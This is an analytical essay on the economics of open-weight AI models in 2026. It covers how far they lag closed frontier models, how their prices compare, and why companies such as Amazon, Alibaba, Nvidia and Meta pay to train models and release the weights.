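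Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its overall capability close to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on graduate-level science questions, at 91%, but on PortBench it scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Of the nine capability tests newly reported for GLM-5.2, only PortBench had private tasks, so CAISI has less evidence about how the model performs on unseen tasks than about its overall capability.

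CAISI's lags are close to those from the ECI and far from those on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index:

| Model | CAISI | ECI | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | about 8 months | 8.5 months | 2.2 months |
| GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months |

Not all public scores overstate the abilities of open-weight models. The ECI draws heavily on public benchmarks, yet its results are consistent with those of a government tester that ran its own evaluations. The short lags come from which tests were chosen.

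CAISI's later assessments cover only hacking, so they don't measure how far open-weight models lag overall. The first was of Moonshot's Kimi K3. On the model's launch day in July, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) said it might rival the best American systems. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind them at hacking. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That was still the latest model assessment on NIST's list of CAISI news in early December, so there was none for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

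### Models that laboratories hold back

Every lag so far is between publicly available models. Closed laboratories finish models long before they sell them, so open-weight models are further behind the best existing model than these lags show. If a laboratory holds a finished model for H days before releasing it, an open-weight model that matches it R days after that release is R + H days behind.

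Laboratories rarely publish H, but Cloutier and colleagues give two dated cases. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 218 days after it finished training the model. For Anthropic's Mythos, they assume that training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the public release of Claude Fable 5. Fasano and colleagues explain that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted security teams in April, before that release, so that they could repair software before attackers had a similar model.

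Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days by Raschka's count. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 for 114 days before release, the full lag would be 178 days, or about six months. With GPT-4's 218 days, it would be just over nine months. Both estimates are probably too high, because a minor update such as Fable 5.1 should need less time before release than a new generation. A model is also unfinished when training ends, since the developer still has to test it and often continues to tune it. Moonshot also had Kimi before outsiders did, so a comparison of what the laboratories can build should subtract the time Moonshot held it.

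A held-back model's lead may be large in one skill and small in another. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, scored 41%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. On PortBench, Mythos Preview was only 2 points above GPT-5.5.

Cloutier and colleagues cite these delays to answer the objection that open-weight models catch up faster only because closed laboratories now spend longer on safety tests. The delay was longer for GPT-4, so safety testing is a poor explanation for the recent faster catch-up, though it may become a better one. By August 2026 some American laboratories were slowing their releases over security risks while Chinese ones pressed ahead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

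### Are the tests unfair to open-weight models?

The developer sets up a closed model, but someone testing an open-weight model has to choose the hardware, the rounding of the weights, the prompt and the length of the answers, and can get any of them wrong. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and the model scored within 2 points of GPT-5.5 on all three tests. Without the prompt, its scores were 5 to 10% lower, so a tester who left it out would have reported a clear gap that hardly existed. UK AISI accepts that its tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

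Errors of this size cannot explain the largest gaps. CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations and still measured a difference of 36 points on PortBench. Better settings would also help closed models, because CAISI ran them in the same plain agent program instead of their developers' own products. Those products matter in daily use. SemiAnalysis staff preferred working with Claude Fable 5 even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their own combined measure, and they cited Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, as part of the reason.

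### When an older level is enough

A lag matters only to people who need what the newest models can do. In Amazon's table, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 89.0 on GDPval-AA, a public test of professional work, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 84.4. Muse Spark Open, one of the weaker models on Amazon's coding tests, scores 86.3. Like other tests, GDPval-AA may no longer distinguish between strong models, but a buyer whose work resembles its tasks has little reason to pay more for a frontier model.

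Price then matters more than rank. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest American model of similar ability, on tasks both could solve. V4-Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and close enough to the frontier. Its chairmen compare the models to the Huawei network equipment that small American carriers kept buying because it was affordable and worked.

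How capable a model needs to be also depends on how closely people supervise it. A programmer who reads every change can work well with a model that often needs correcting, and may prefer short tasks because they make the code easier to follow. A company that wants a model to work alone on a long project has fewer options. Even Ergo, the best open-weight model on Ultra Long Horizon, failed four out of five tasks.

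## Why would anyone pay to train a model and give it away?

Open-weight models are cheap to use partly because the companies that host them don't have to pay for training. The developer pays for it and needs to recover the money somewhere.

### Fixed and marginal cost

Training is a fixed cost, so the developer pays the same amount whether ten people use the model or ten million. The marginal cost, meaning the cost of supplying one more unit, is almost nothing for another copy of the weights. Running the model for another token takes a tiny amount of processor time and electricity.

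The developer of a closed model decides who may sell access, so it can charge more than the marginal cost and put the difference towards training. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found five services selling Claude Sonnet 4 at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. With an open-weight model, a hosting provider that charges double its running costs will lose customers to one that charges less. In 2025, sixteen providers offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5.

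In the summer of 2025, customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. Nagle and Yue attribute most of this difference to competition. But closed developers rarely publish what their models cost to run, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference is profit and how much is higher running costs.

Prices also move more often when several companies sell the same model. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded daily prices for 421 models on the OpenRouter marketplace over the 90 days to 19 November. Of the 732 price changes, 97% were for open-weight models. Four in ten changes returned a model to an earlier price, so prices did not fall steadily.

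### An illustrative budget

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer spends $500 million a year on its open-weight model and customers spend a total of $2 billion a year on running it. The developer serves 20% of this demand itself and keeps 40% of those sales as profit. Its licence also requires other hosts to pay it 10% of their sales.

| Source of money | Calculation | Amount per year |
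|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | 20% × $2 billion × 40% | $160 million |
| Fees from other hosts | 80% × $2 billion × 10% | $160 million |
| Still missing | $500 million − $320 million | $180 million |

Without the fee, the missing amount would be $340 million, or $460 million if competition also reduced the developer's profit margin to 10%.

With the fee and the 40% margin, the developer earns 16 cents from every dollar customers spend, so it would need $3.1 billion of total spending to break even. If it kept the model closed and served everyone at the same margin, it would need only $1.25 billion. Opening the model therefore pays for itself through sales and fees only if it leads customers to spend about two and a half times as much on the model as they would if it were closed.

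Otherwise the missing $180 million has to come from sales of a complementary product or service, an investor, or a government. An investor will eventually want a return, so investment only postpones the problem.

### Selling a complement

A complement is a product that sells better when another product is cheap. If models are free, customers have more money left for the computers that run them. A cloud company with a 30% profit margin could cover the missing $180 million by selling an extra $600 million of computing. If it had a quarter of the cloud market and won only the same share of new sales, customers would have to buy an extra $2.4 billion of computing. The motive to give models away is therefore strongest for companies with a large share of the complement's market.

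Releasing a model makes financial sense if it raises the company's profit on the complement by more than the company loses on the model. Demand data give some evidence that this can happen. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated a short-run price elasticity just above one, meaning that a 10% price cut by one provider raised its usage by slightly more than 10%, so its revenue hardly changed. If this held for the whole market, removing a 40% profit margin from the price would leave total spending about the same, but all of it would go to computing instead of 60%. The real effect is probably smaller, because some of the extra usage in these data shifted from competing providers.

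### Weakening a rival's prices

A company can also release a model to reduce what its rivals can charge. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024), in *Old Moats for New Models*, suggested that open AI might depend on a "rogue" technology giant that used openness to attack established firms. This works only if rivals' prices fall by more than their costs and the company releasing the model earns its money elsewhere.

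On 30 July 2026, for example, two weeks after Kimi K3 appeared, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80% and that of the mid-range Terra by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credited greater efficiency. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that the cuts came only three weeks after launch, and that cheap Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

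OpenAI's explanation seems incomplete. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that improvements to its low-level code had reduced serving costs by 20%, far less than the cut to Luna's price. OpenAI may have made other savings or accepted a lower profit. It kept the price of Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (2026). Any price pressure from open-weight models was therefore mostly on OpenAI's cheaper models.

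This doesn't show that Moonshot released Kimi K3 to lower OpenAI's prices. Moonshot sells access to its own models, so a price war hurts it too. The motive makes more sense for a company like Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising.

### Gaining users and developers

Free weights attract programmers, who build tools and modified versions that make the model more useful to others. By August 2026, people had published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to a count by Hugging Face. The original model's developer benefits if some of these people later pay for its services, or if their work helps it build a better model, but it learns little from people who run private copies.

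Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure the benefit using 28 months of data from Hugging Face. They estimated that immediate gains covered less than half of the cost of openness, and attributed the rest to future benefits. An extra hundred outside developers was associated with a gain of 0.05 in the quality of the company's next model on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large given that the median model scored 0.169. Qwen was the only one of four major developers with a clear short-term gain. For DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

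These results are weaker than they sound because Jamison and Yu inferred what openness cost the companies instead of observing it. They based the inference on how open the companies chose to be, assuming that those choices maximised profit. On that assumption, a company that opened its models by mistake, or to please its government, would also seem to expect large future gains.

### Researchers, computing capacity and national policy

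Releasing weights may help a laboratory recruit, since some researchers may prefer to work where others can study and use what they make. Comparing a laboratory's hiring and resignations before and after it changed its release policy would test this. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) found that releasing an advanced model increased research-related activity, but this is weak evidence about who the developer could hire. A laboratory can also keep its weights private and give its staff recognition by publishing papers. Recruitment is probably a side benefit rather than a reason to give up $180 million a year.

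Using other companies' computing capacity is a more convincing motive, at least for Chinese companies. Moonshot didn't have enough processors to serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that releasing the weights "unlock[s] all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built. If the developer in the illustrative budget couldn't have served the other $1.6 billion of demand, it loses few sales by letting others do so. Outside hosts can be very large. Cloutier and colleagues report that one of them, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. If capacity is the motive, a developer should become less willing to release weights once it has enough processors. Chan doesn't think the shortage fully explains China's open releases, and it doesn't explain Amazon's at all.

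Governments may want open-weight models for influence abroad or independence from foreign suppliers. Nagle argues in Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that poorer countries will turn to open models, and that American influence may shrink if those models all come from China. State money or pressure matters to a company's decision if the company would otherwise have kept the weights private. National policy can't be the general explanation, because companies release weights in countries with very different policies.

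### When does opening a model pay?

Habibi found that companies were less likely to open a model the further it was ahead of its rivals, and that large technology companies were more likely to open theirs. In his formal model, a company that opens its AI model gives up immediate income from licences and access in return for faster technical progress. A company with a strong lead has more income to lose. This fits the 2026 market, where most companies that release their best weights are behind the frontier.

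Jamison and Yu's estimates point the same way. If q is a model's quality, the effect of greater openness on its adoption is:

effect of openness = 6.45 − 14.92 × q

The effect is positive at the median quality of 0.169, reaches zero at 0.43, and is negative for the best models in the data, which scored up to 0.575. The effect may turn negative because the best models are too large for most people to run themselves, so the right to download them is worth less.

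Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a developer that sets a licence fee and a degree of openness, knowing that a rival will arrive later. A customer builds a product on the developer's model and gets better at adapting it with experience. Openness makes this work easier, but it also makes switching to the rival easier, because published tools and settings can be reused. The developer's best strategy depends on how much the experience matters:

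- If it matters little, the customer will leave anyway. The developer opens the model fully and charges a high fee while it can.
- If it matters somewhat, the developer keeps the high fee but withholds information to make switching harder.
- If it matters a lot, the developer lowers the fee so that the customer uses the model more. It can then afford to be more open, because the customer's experience discourages switching.

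A company may therefore release its weights either because it expects to lose its customers or because it is confident of keeping them. The economic model assumes that an open developer can still charge for use. That holds for developers with their own hosting service or a licence with fees, but customers can download DeepSeek's MIT-licensed weights and pay it nothing.

Rules and subsidies can also have unexpected effects on fees. In the third case, a law requiring full openness would remove the developer's reason to keep its fee low, so the developer would raise it. A subsidy for customers can lead the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) uses game theory to study the related question of how developers respond to different legal definitions of openness.

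### The $25 billion that users didn't save

Nagle and Yue found that many customers in 2025 paid for closed models when an open one was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks. For example, Qwen 235B scored 75% on graduate-level science questions and cost $0.18 per million input tokens. GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00, yet it had far more users.

Researchers took 14 weeks of usage data from OpenRouter and looked for a cheaper, higher-scoring open model to replace each closed one. Where they found a match, they calculated what customers would have paid if all of the closed model's usage had moved to it. Customers would have saved 57% to 80%, with a median of 71%, depending on the benchmark and on how the researchers chose between several matches. In a market estimated at $35.1 billion, the median saving would be $24.8 billion a year. With other estimates of the market's size, the saving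 ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

The true saving was probably smaller. OpenRouter handled only about half a percent of that market. The calculation ignores the cost of switching and assumes that both models need the same number of tokens for a task. It also relies on published tests, which can overstate how well open-weight models perform. Nagle (2025) adds in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* that closed providers can offer contractual assurances that open models may lack. A customer who pays extra for those isn't necessarily wasting money.

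Nagle and Yue also estimated that open models were already saving their users between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year compared with closed alternatives. The estimate leaves out any effect that competition from open models had on closed models' prices.

### Usage has grown faster than spending

Customers have since moved to open-weight models in large numbers. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows that these models' share of tokens on its marketplace rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. On a second marketplace, run by the web-hosting company Vercel, their share rose from 11% in April to 36% in July. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that it had reached 56% by August. Both marketplaces make it easy to switch models, so open-weight models probably have a larger share there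 than in the market as a whole.

Spending has shifted toward open-weight models much less than token use has. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter, and open-weight models received less than 9% of spending on Vercel in July. An open-weight model can account for a large share of tokens but a small share of revenue, and most of that revenue may go to other companies that host the model rather than to its developer.

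From early January to late November, OpenRouter's paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold, so the average price per token fell by 84%. Cheaper models explain only part of the drop. AI agents, which sent 79% of tokens in November, also read the same material repeatedly, and providers charge much less for text they have already stored.

### Are open-weight models still the best value?

They may have lost this advantage, at least for now. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) looked for the most capable model at each of 201 budgets, from 1% to 300% of GPT-5's cost per task. An open-weight model was the most capable at 41% of the budgets in June, but at only 3% on 31 October. Village attributes the drop to new low-cost models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek may also have contributed, since Mozilla reports that it raised its output prices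 by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August.

The 3% figure comes from a blog post by a company that sells data tools, and it depends on the company's own estimates of capability and cost. It rises to 16% with a wider range of budgets. The measure also exaggerates changes, because a model that offers slightly worse value than the winner gets no credit. The open-weight share rose from 7% in mid-2025 to 52% three months later, after a single DeepSeek release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights and Amazon's Ergo both came out after the October measurement.

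Separate figures for July make the general finding more plausible. According to ZURB, a design company citing another newsletter, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored the same on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but a task cost about $0.37 with GLM-5.2 and $0.21 with Luna. GLM-5.2 used about 43,000 tokens per task, three times as many as the closed model Grok 4.5. A model with a low price per token can therefore be expensive to use.

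The growth in open-weight usage is consistent with this. Village gives every budget equal weight, but customers may send most of their tokens to a few cheap models. Some also choose open weights for privacy or control, or stay with a model that was the best value when they adopted it. If cheaper closed models started to win these customers back, open-weight developers would find it harder to pay for training. In the illustrative budget, halving customers' spending to $1 billion would raise the shortfall from $180 million to $340 million, because the training bill would stay the same.

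## What do cloud and chip companies gain from open weights?

Amazon forecasts capital spending of $220 billion for 2026, according to Herrera's *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (2026). The $180 million shortfall in the illustrative budget is less than a thousandth of that. A company of this size can pay for an open-weight model for as long as it likes, if the model helps it sell something else. What it sells affects which models it gives away and how good they need to be.

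### Amazon

Ergo is the first model from what Matt Wood, chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud division, calls a "production line". Wood said that Amazon began building it about eleven months before the release and that more models will follow (Fried, 2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*).

Amazon sells access to Ergo through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Fried points out that Amazon can give the model away and still make money running it, which is harder for a company that only makes models. A customer who runs Ergo on Bedrock may also keep data in Amazon's cloud and pay for other services there.

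Few customers will run Ergo on their own machines. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), the smallest official version is 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 processors or eight of its B200s. LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) also predicts that the model's size will make it hard to run on a company's own premises. Most users will therefore rent it from a hosting provider, and the licence lets Amazon choose the large ones. A company that sells access to Ergo needs a separate contract with Amazon if its revenue exceeds $20 million in twelve months. The limit applies to all revenue, including that of affiliated companies, so Microsoft and Google are far above it. A company that only builds Ergo into its own product, such as a customer-support chat, needs no separate contract.

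Amazon's customers can use the model freely, while Amazon's biggest competitors have to negotiate to use it. This protects Amazon's profit margin from the price competition that DeepSeek's MIT licence allows.

### Ergo and Amazon's chips

Ergo also gives customers a reason to use Trainium, Amazon's own line of AI processors. Many companies that train models stay with Nvidia because they have written so much of their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Herrera notes that customers depend less on CUDA when they only run models, which is also when they are most sensitive to price. Amazon did part of Ergo's later training on Trainium and runs the model on Trainium3, where it generates more than 400 tokens a second.

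A new system, Trainium3SR, raises this to 2,200 by processing the prompt on Trainium3 and writing the answer on a second chip with a large amount of fast built-in memory. A processor can work on all the tokens of a prompt at once, but the model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to fetch all the active weights from memory. In the 626-gigabyte version, Ergo's 55 billion active parameters take up about 31 gigabytes. Writing 400 tokens a second for a single user would therefore mean moving about 12 terabytes a second, and writing 2,200 would mean moving 69 terabytes a second. Real systems can move less data, for example by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together, but memory speed still limits how fast they can write.

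Amazon's new system, Ergo, is partly a demonstration of what its hardware can do. Peter DeSantis, the Amazon executive responsible for models and chips, said that Amazon would also tune other companies' models for Ergo. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Ergo is still in limited preview and that Amazon has not published a price.

Customers can run Ergo on other hardware, but Amazon has a head start. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that found it unclear how easy it would be at first to run Ergo on other hardware. The day after the release, only a pre-release version of vLLM, one of the most popular programs for running open-weight models, supported Ergo. But European customers can use Ergo on Bedrock only if they accept that Amazon may process their requests anywhere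 in the world. KIberblick points out that this is a problem for companies with strict data-protection requirements. They would have to run the model themselves or find another host.

### Why Amazon didn't just host Chinese models

Amazon could have just kept selling access to Chinese open-weight models, whose developers had paid for the training. But DeSantis said at Ergo's launch that relying on a few mostly Chinese suppliers made customers worry about continuity of supply, security and new regulations, as Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Herrera that Amazon often makes its own version of a service it already offers. Ergo also makes Amazon less dependent on its suppliers' licences. For example, Amazon needs Moonshot's agreement to host Kimi K3 because Amazon's revenue is far above the $20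 million limit in the model's licence.

Demand for open-weight models was also growing quickly. Their share of tokens on a service that the data company Databricks runs for passing requests to AI models rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November, Millward reports. In a Capgemini survey, 59% of senior executives said their AI spending had significantly exceeded the budget, by an average of 24%.

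Ergo is only slightly cheaper to use than its strongest Chinese rival, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In Amazon's own measurements on its private software test, Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task and Kimi cost $1.58. Ergo also averaged 14.3 minutes per task against Kimi's 21.7, but these times depend partly on the hardware, so another host might run Kimi faster. Ergo's speed and its American developer are probably both stronger reasons to choose it than a saving of 17 cents per task.

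Amazon could have sold Ergo cheaply on Bedrock and kept the weights closed. Microsoft, which also runs a huge cloud business, competes on price with its own models, and Herrera lists it among the companies that build closed ones. But customers want the control that a download gives them, and Amazon gives up little revenue by offering one, because the licence limits rival hosts and the hardware requirements limit who else can run the model.

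### Alibaba

The Chinese company Alibaba has online shopping and large cloud businesses, and also designs its own AI chips. Its Qwen models have been open-weight for longer than Amazon's, and the small ones run on ordinary computers. Someone who learns to build with a free Qwen model may later rent processors from Alibaba or pay for a larger model. Alibaba kept some larger models closed, including Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, the flagships of their generations, and customers had to pay to use them through its services.

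Alibaba's cloud revenue rose by 53% to 61 billion yuan (about $9.1 billion) in the quarter to 30 September 2026, and revenue from AI-related products more than doubled, as it had in each of the previous twelve quarters. These products brought in $2.7 billion, or 29% of the total, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Some of the cloud revenue comes from Alibaba's own AI laboratory, which uses the cloud to train and run models. But revenue from outside customers grew by 64%, faster than the total, so internal use can't explain the growth. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* reports that Alibaba attributes its growth in recurring revenue from those customers largely to the adoption of AI-related products.

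It is hard to say how much of this comes from giving Qwen away, because the sales figures combine customers who came for Qwen with customers who wanted processors for something else. Some would also have chosen Alibaba's cloud anyway.

The costs are easier to see. Alibaba reports the results of its AI laboratory together with those of its Qwen apps for consumers and offices. In the same quarter, this combined unit had revenue of $0.66 billion and an adjusted loss of about $1.6 billion, three times the loss of a year earlier. The cloud business's adjusted profit of $1.3 billion would not have covered that loss, so the online shopping business, which made $5.8 billion, had to cover the rest.

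To cover the loss entirely with extra cloud sales at the cloud business's 14.5% profit margin, Alibaba would need another $10.8 billion of revenue every quarter, more than the whole cloud business takes in now. This overstates the revenue needed to pay for the open models, since 饶 attributes the larger loss partly to the cost of running the Qwen app for consumers, which Alibaba would bear even if it published no weights. The margin on additional sales may also be higher than the average. Still, selling a complement such as cloud services does not automatically pay for a model, even at one of China's largest cloud companies.

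Alibaba is betting that its cloud business will grow large enough to cover its AI losses. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, wants more than $100 billion of annual cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030, at a margin of 20%. That would be a profit of at least $20 billion a year, over three times the AI unit's current annualized loss.

Until then, Alibaba has to pay for the data centres. 陈 (2026) reports in *阿里最新财报* that capital spending rose 60% on the year to $7.5 billion in the September quarter. Including this spending, $5.1 billion more cash left the company than came in that quarter. Alibaba had also sold new shares worth 80 billion Hong Kong dollars in August to pay for AI. Wu expects cash flow to turn positive only in the second half of 2028, and has said that changing rules on access to computing power may force Alibaba to scale back its long-term investment plans. Alibaba can afford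 its free models for now, but it has less room for prolonged losses than Amazon's spending might suggest cloud companies have.

### Nvidia and Huawei

Nvidia earns money whenever a company buys its processors to train or run a model, whether or not the model is open, but the number of buyers matters. If a few giants made every important model, each could bargain hard over prices or design its own chips, as Amazon has done with Trainium and Google with its TPUs. Amazon still advertises that it hosts the largest clusters of Nvidia processors. Smaller companies can't afford to design competitive AI chips, so Nvidia benefits if thousands of them can build on free models instead of renting finished ones from a giant.

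Nvidia executives confirmed in March 2026 that the company planned to spend $26 billion on open models over five years. That averages $5.2 billion a year, ten times the cost of the model in the illustrative budget. Nvidia also publishes much of the training data and many of the training methods for its Nemotron models, which makes them more open than most competing models. This suits a chip seller because a company that uses Nvidia's methods to train its own model needs many more processors than one that only runs or adjusts finished weights.

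Nvidia's Nemotron models have been far from the frontier. In September, Nemotron 3 Ultra was 17 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Amazon's comparison, it scored 78.7 on the test of professional work, not far below Claude Fable 5.2, but only 3.7 on DeepSWE, where no other model scored below 42. The DeepSWE score is so low that Nemotron may not have worked properly with Amazon's test set-up, and it was also older than most of the models in the comparison. But Nvidia can gain from Nemotron without leading any ranking, as long as other companies use it as a starting point and buy processors to develop it further.

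Huawei has a similar interest in China, where American export controls have restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips. It sells its own AI processors, called Ascend, and in June 2025 it released the weights of two Pangu models trained on them, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Later that summer it announced that it would also open CANN, the Ascend equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software. A free model trained on Ascend shows hesitant customers that the chips work, and open software makes it easier for other laboratories to move their models over. Huawei gains more from having one popular model from another laboratory run well on its chips than from a slight improvement to Pangu. Alibaba is both a customer for AI hardware and a competitor to Huawei. It plans to start selling its next processor, the Zhenwu V900, in the first quarter of 2027.

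### Meta and Google

Meta gets most of its money from advertising, so a free model helps its sales less directly than it helps a cloud company's. When Mark Zuckerberg explained in July 2024 why Meta published Llama's weights, he wrote that selling access to models was not the company's business. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed technology, as it had depended on Apple's rules for phone apps. If outsiders improved Llama and built tools around it, Meta could use their work in its own products.

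These reasons turned out to be weak. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, and its next model family, Muse, began with closed models. Meta returned to open weights in October 2026 with Muse Spark Open, but only for part of its range, and Herrera still counted it among the builders of closed models that December. A cloud company that stops releasing models may lose customers who came for them. Meta had no such revenue to lose, so it could change its policy at little cost, and could do so again.

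Muse Spark Open is also weak at writing software, the area where the strongest open-weight developers compete hardest. It scored 28.1 on Amazon's private software test, less than half of Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. It did much better on professional work. That may be enough for Meta's own purposes, since advertising and social apps mostly don't need a model that can write software unsupervised for hours.

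Google keeps its best models, the Gemini family, closed and earns money from them through subscriptions, its cloud and its own products. Its open-weight models, the Gemma family, are much smaller. The largest version of Gemma 4, which came out in April 2026, has 31 billion parameters, about a ninetieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. It can run on a single powerful processor, and the smallest versions run on phones. Developers who need a more capable model than Gemma may pay for Gemini or for computing on Google's cloud. Google would lose much more than Amazon by releasing its best weights, because many people already pay for its best model.

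### Frontier or good enough?

Amazon's managers give slightly different answers. Wood told Fried that the company has "high ambition for Ergo itself and future models". Mzekandaba reports that DeSantis defined the frontier as a combination of capability, speed and cost, and said that Ergo "hits the sweet spot" for most of what customers use AI for today. DeSantis acknowledged it was not quite as good as the latest closed models. Outside analysts were blunter. Gualtieri said that Ergo "doesn't leapfrog anyone", and Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy told Herrera that Amazon had decided to compete on cost and efficiency.

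Amazon has a financial reason to stop there, because it also sells closed models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task costs a customer $6 with another developer's closed model on Bedrock, and that Amazon keeps $1.50 after paying the developer and its own costs. With Ergo, the same task costs $1.41, the average on Amazon's private test. If Amazon keeps 40% of that, it earns 56 cents. Amazon then earns less from a customer who switches from the closed model to Ergo, unless the customer runs at least 2.7 times as many tasks. A customer who switches to Ergo from Kimi on another company's servers brings in 56 cents per task that Amazon would not otherwise have earned. Under these assumptions, Amazon profits most from Ergo when it attracts customers from other open-weight models rather than from Anthropic's.

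Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024 and also owns a stake in OpenAI, while Google is a shareholder in Anthropic. An open-weight model good enough to replace Claude would reduce the value of these investments.

Amazon would still benefit from matching the best closed models, because it would no longer have to share its revenue with their developers and because stronger models can take on longer tasks that use more computing. These benefits are a good reason to train a frontier model but a poor reason to release its weights. Customers would pay much more for such a model than for Ergo, and Amazon could collect that money only by controlling who runs it. Habibi's finding that companies are less likely to open a model when they are far ahead fits this case well.

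Nvidia is the exception among these companies because it has no closed model to protect, and its chip sales matter far more to it than its investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. An open-weight model at the frontier could create thousands of new customers for its processors. If any company on this list spends heavily to bring open-weight models level with closed ones, it will probably be Nvidia. But Nemotron's poor results suggest that money may not be enough. Moonshot, Z.ai, Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab are all far smaller than Nvidia and Meta, yet each has an open-weight model that beat both Meta's Muse Spark Open and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on DeepSWE.

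The quality a model needs to help sell a complement also keeps rising. Hardly anyone would choose a 2024 model for programming today, even for free, so Amazon has to keep training new ones. How good they must be depends largely on the free alternatives. DeSantis presented Ergo as ahead of the best models of a few months earlier, but customers choosing an open-weight model will compare it with Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3. Cloud companies have to stay close to the smaller laboratories that publish such strong models. If those laboratories ran out of money or stopped releasing their weights, Amazon could improve Ergo more slowly and still have one of the best open-weight models to sell.

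## Can trading profits, investors and licence fees support open-weight laboratories?

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have no online shopping or advertising business to cover their losses, as Alibaba and Meta do. DeepSeek began with money from a hedge fund, and most of the others have relied on investors from the start. In July 2026, Moonshot also began asking the companies that host its models for a share of their sales.

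### A hedge fund's computers

High-Flyer is a Chinese quantitative hedge fund. It uses software to find patterns in market data to trade on, which takes a lot of computing. Around 2020, High-Flyer spent about 200 million yuan on a cluster of some 1,100 processors, and in 2021 it began a second one with a budget of about 1 billion yuan (a yuan was worth about 15 US cents in 2026). The second cluster grew to roughly 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors, which the United States barred from export to China in 2022. So when High-Flyer's co-founder Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek in 2023, he already had hardware that other Chinese start-ups could no longer easily buy.

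Hedge funds usually charge a small yearly fee on the money they manage, plus a share of any gains. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that High-Flyer managed more than 70 billion yuan and that its funds had returned about 57% on average in 2025. An industry estimate put its income for that year at over $700 million, or around 5 billion yuan. High-Flyer also had to pay staff and taxes, so only part of this was available for DeepSeek. In a year without gains, it would collect only the yearly fee.

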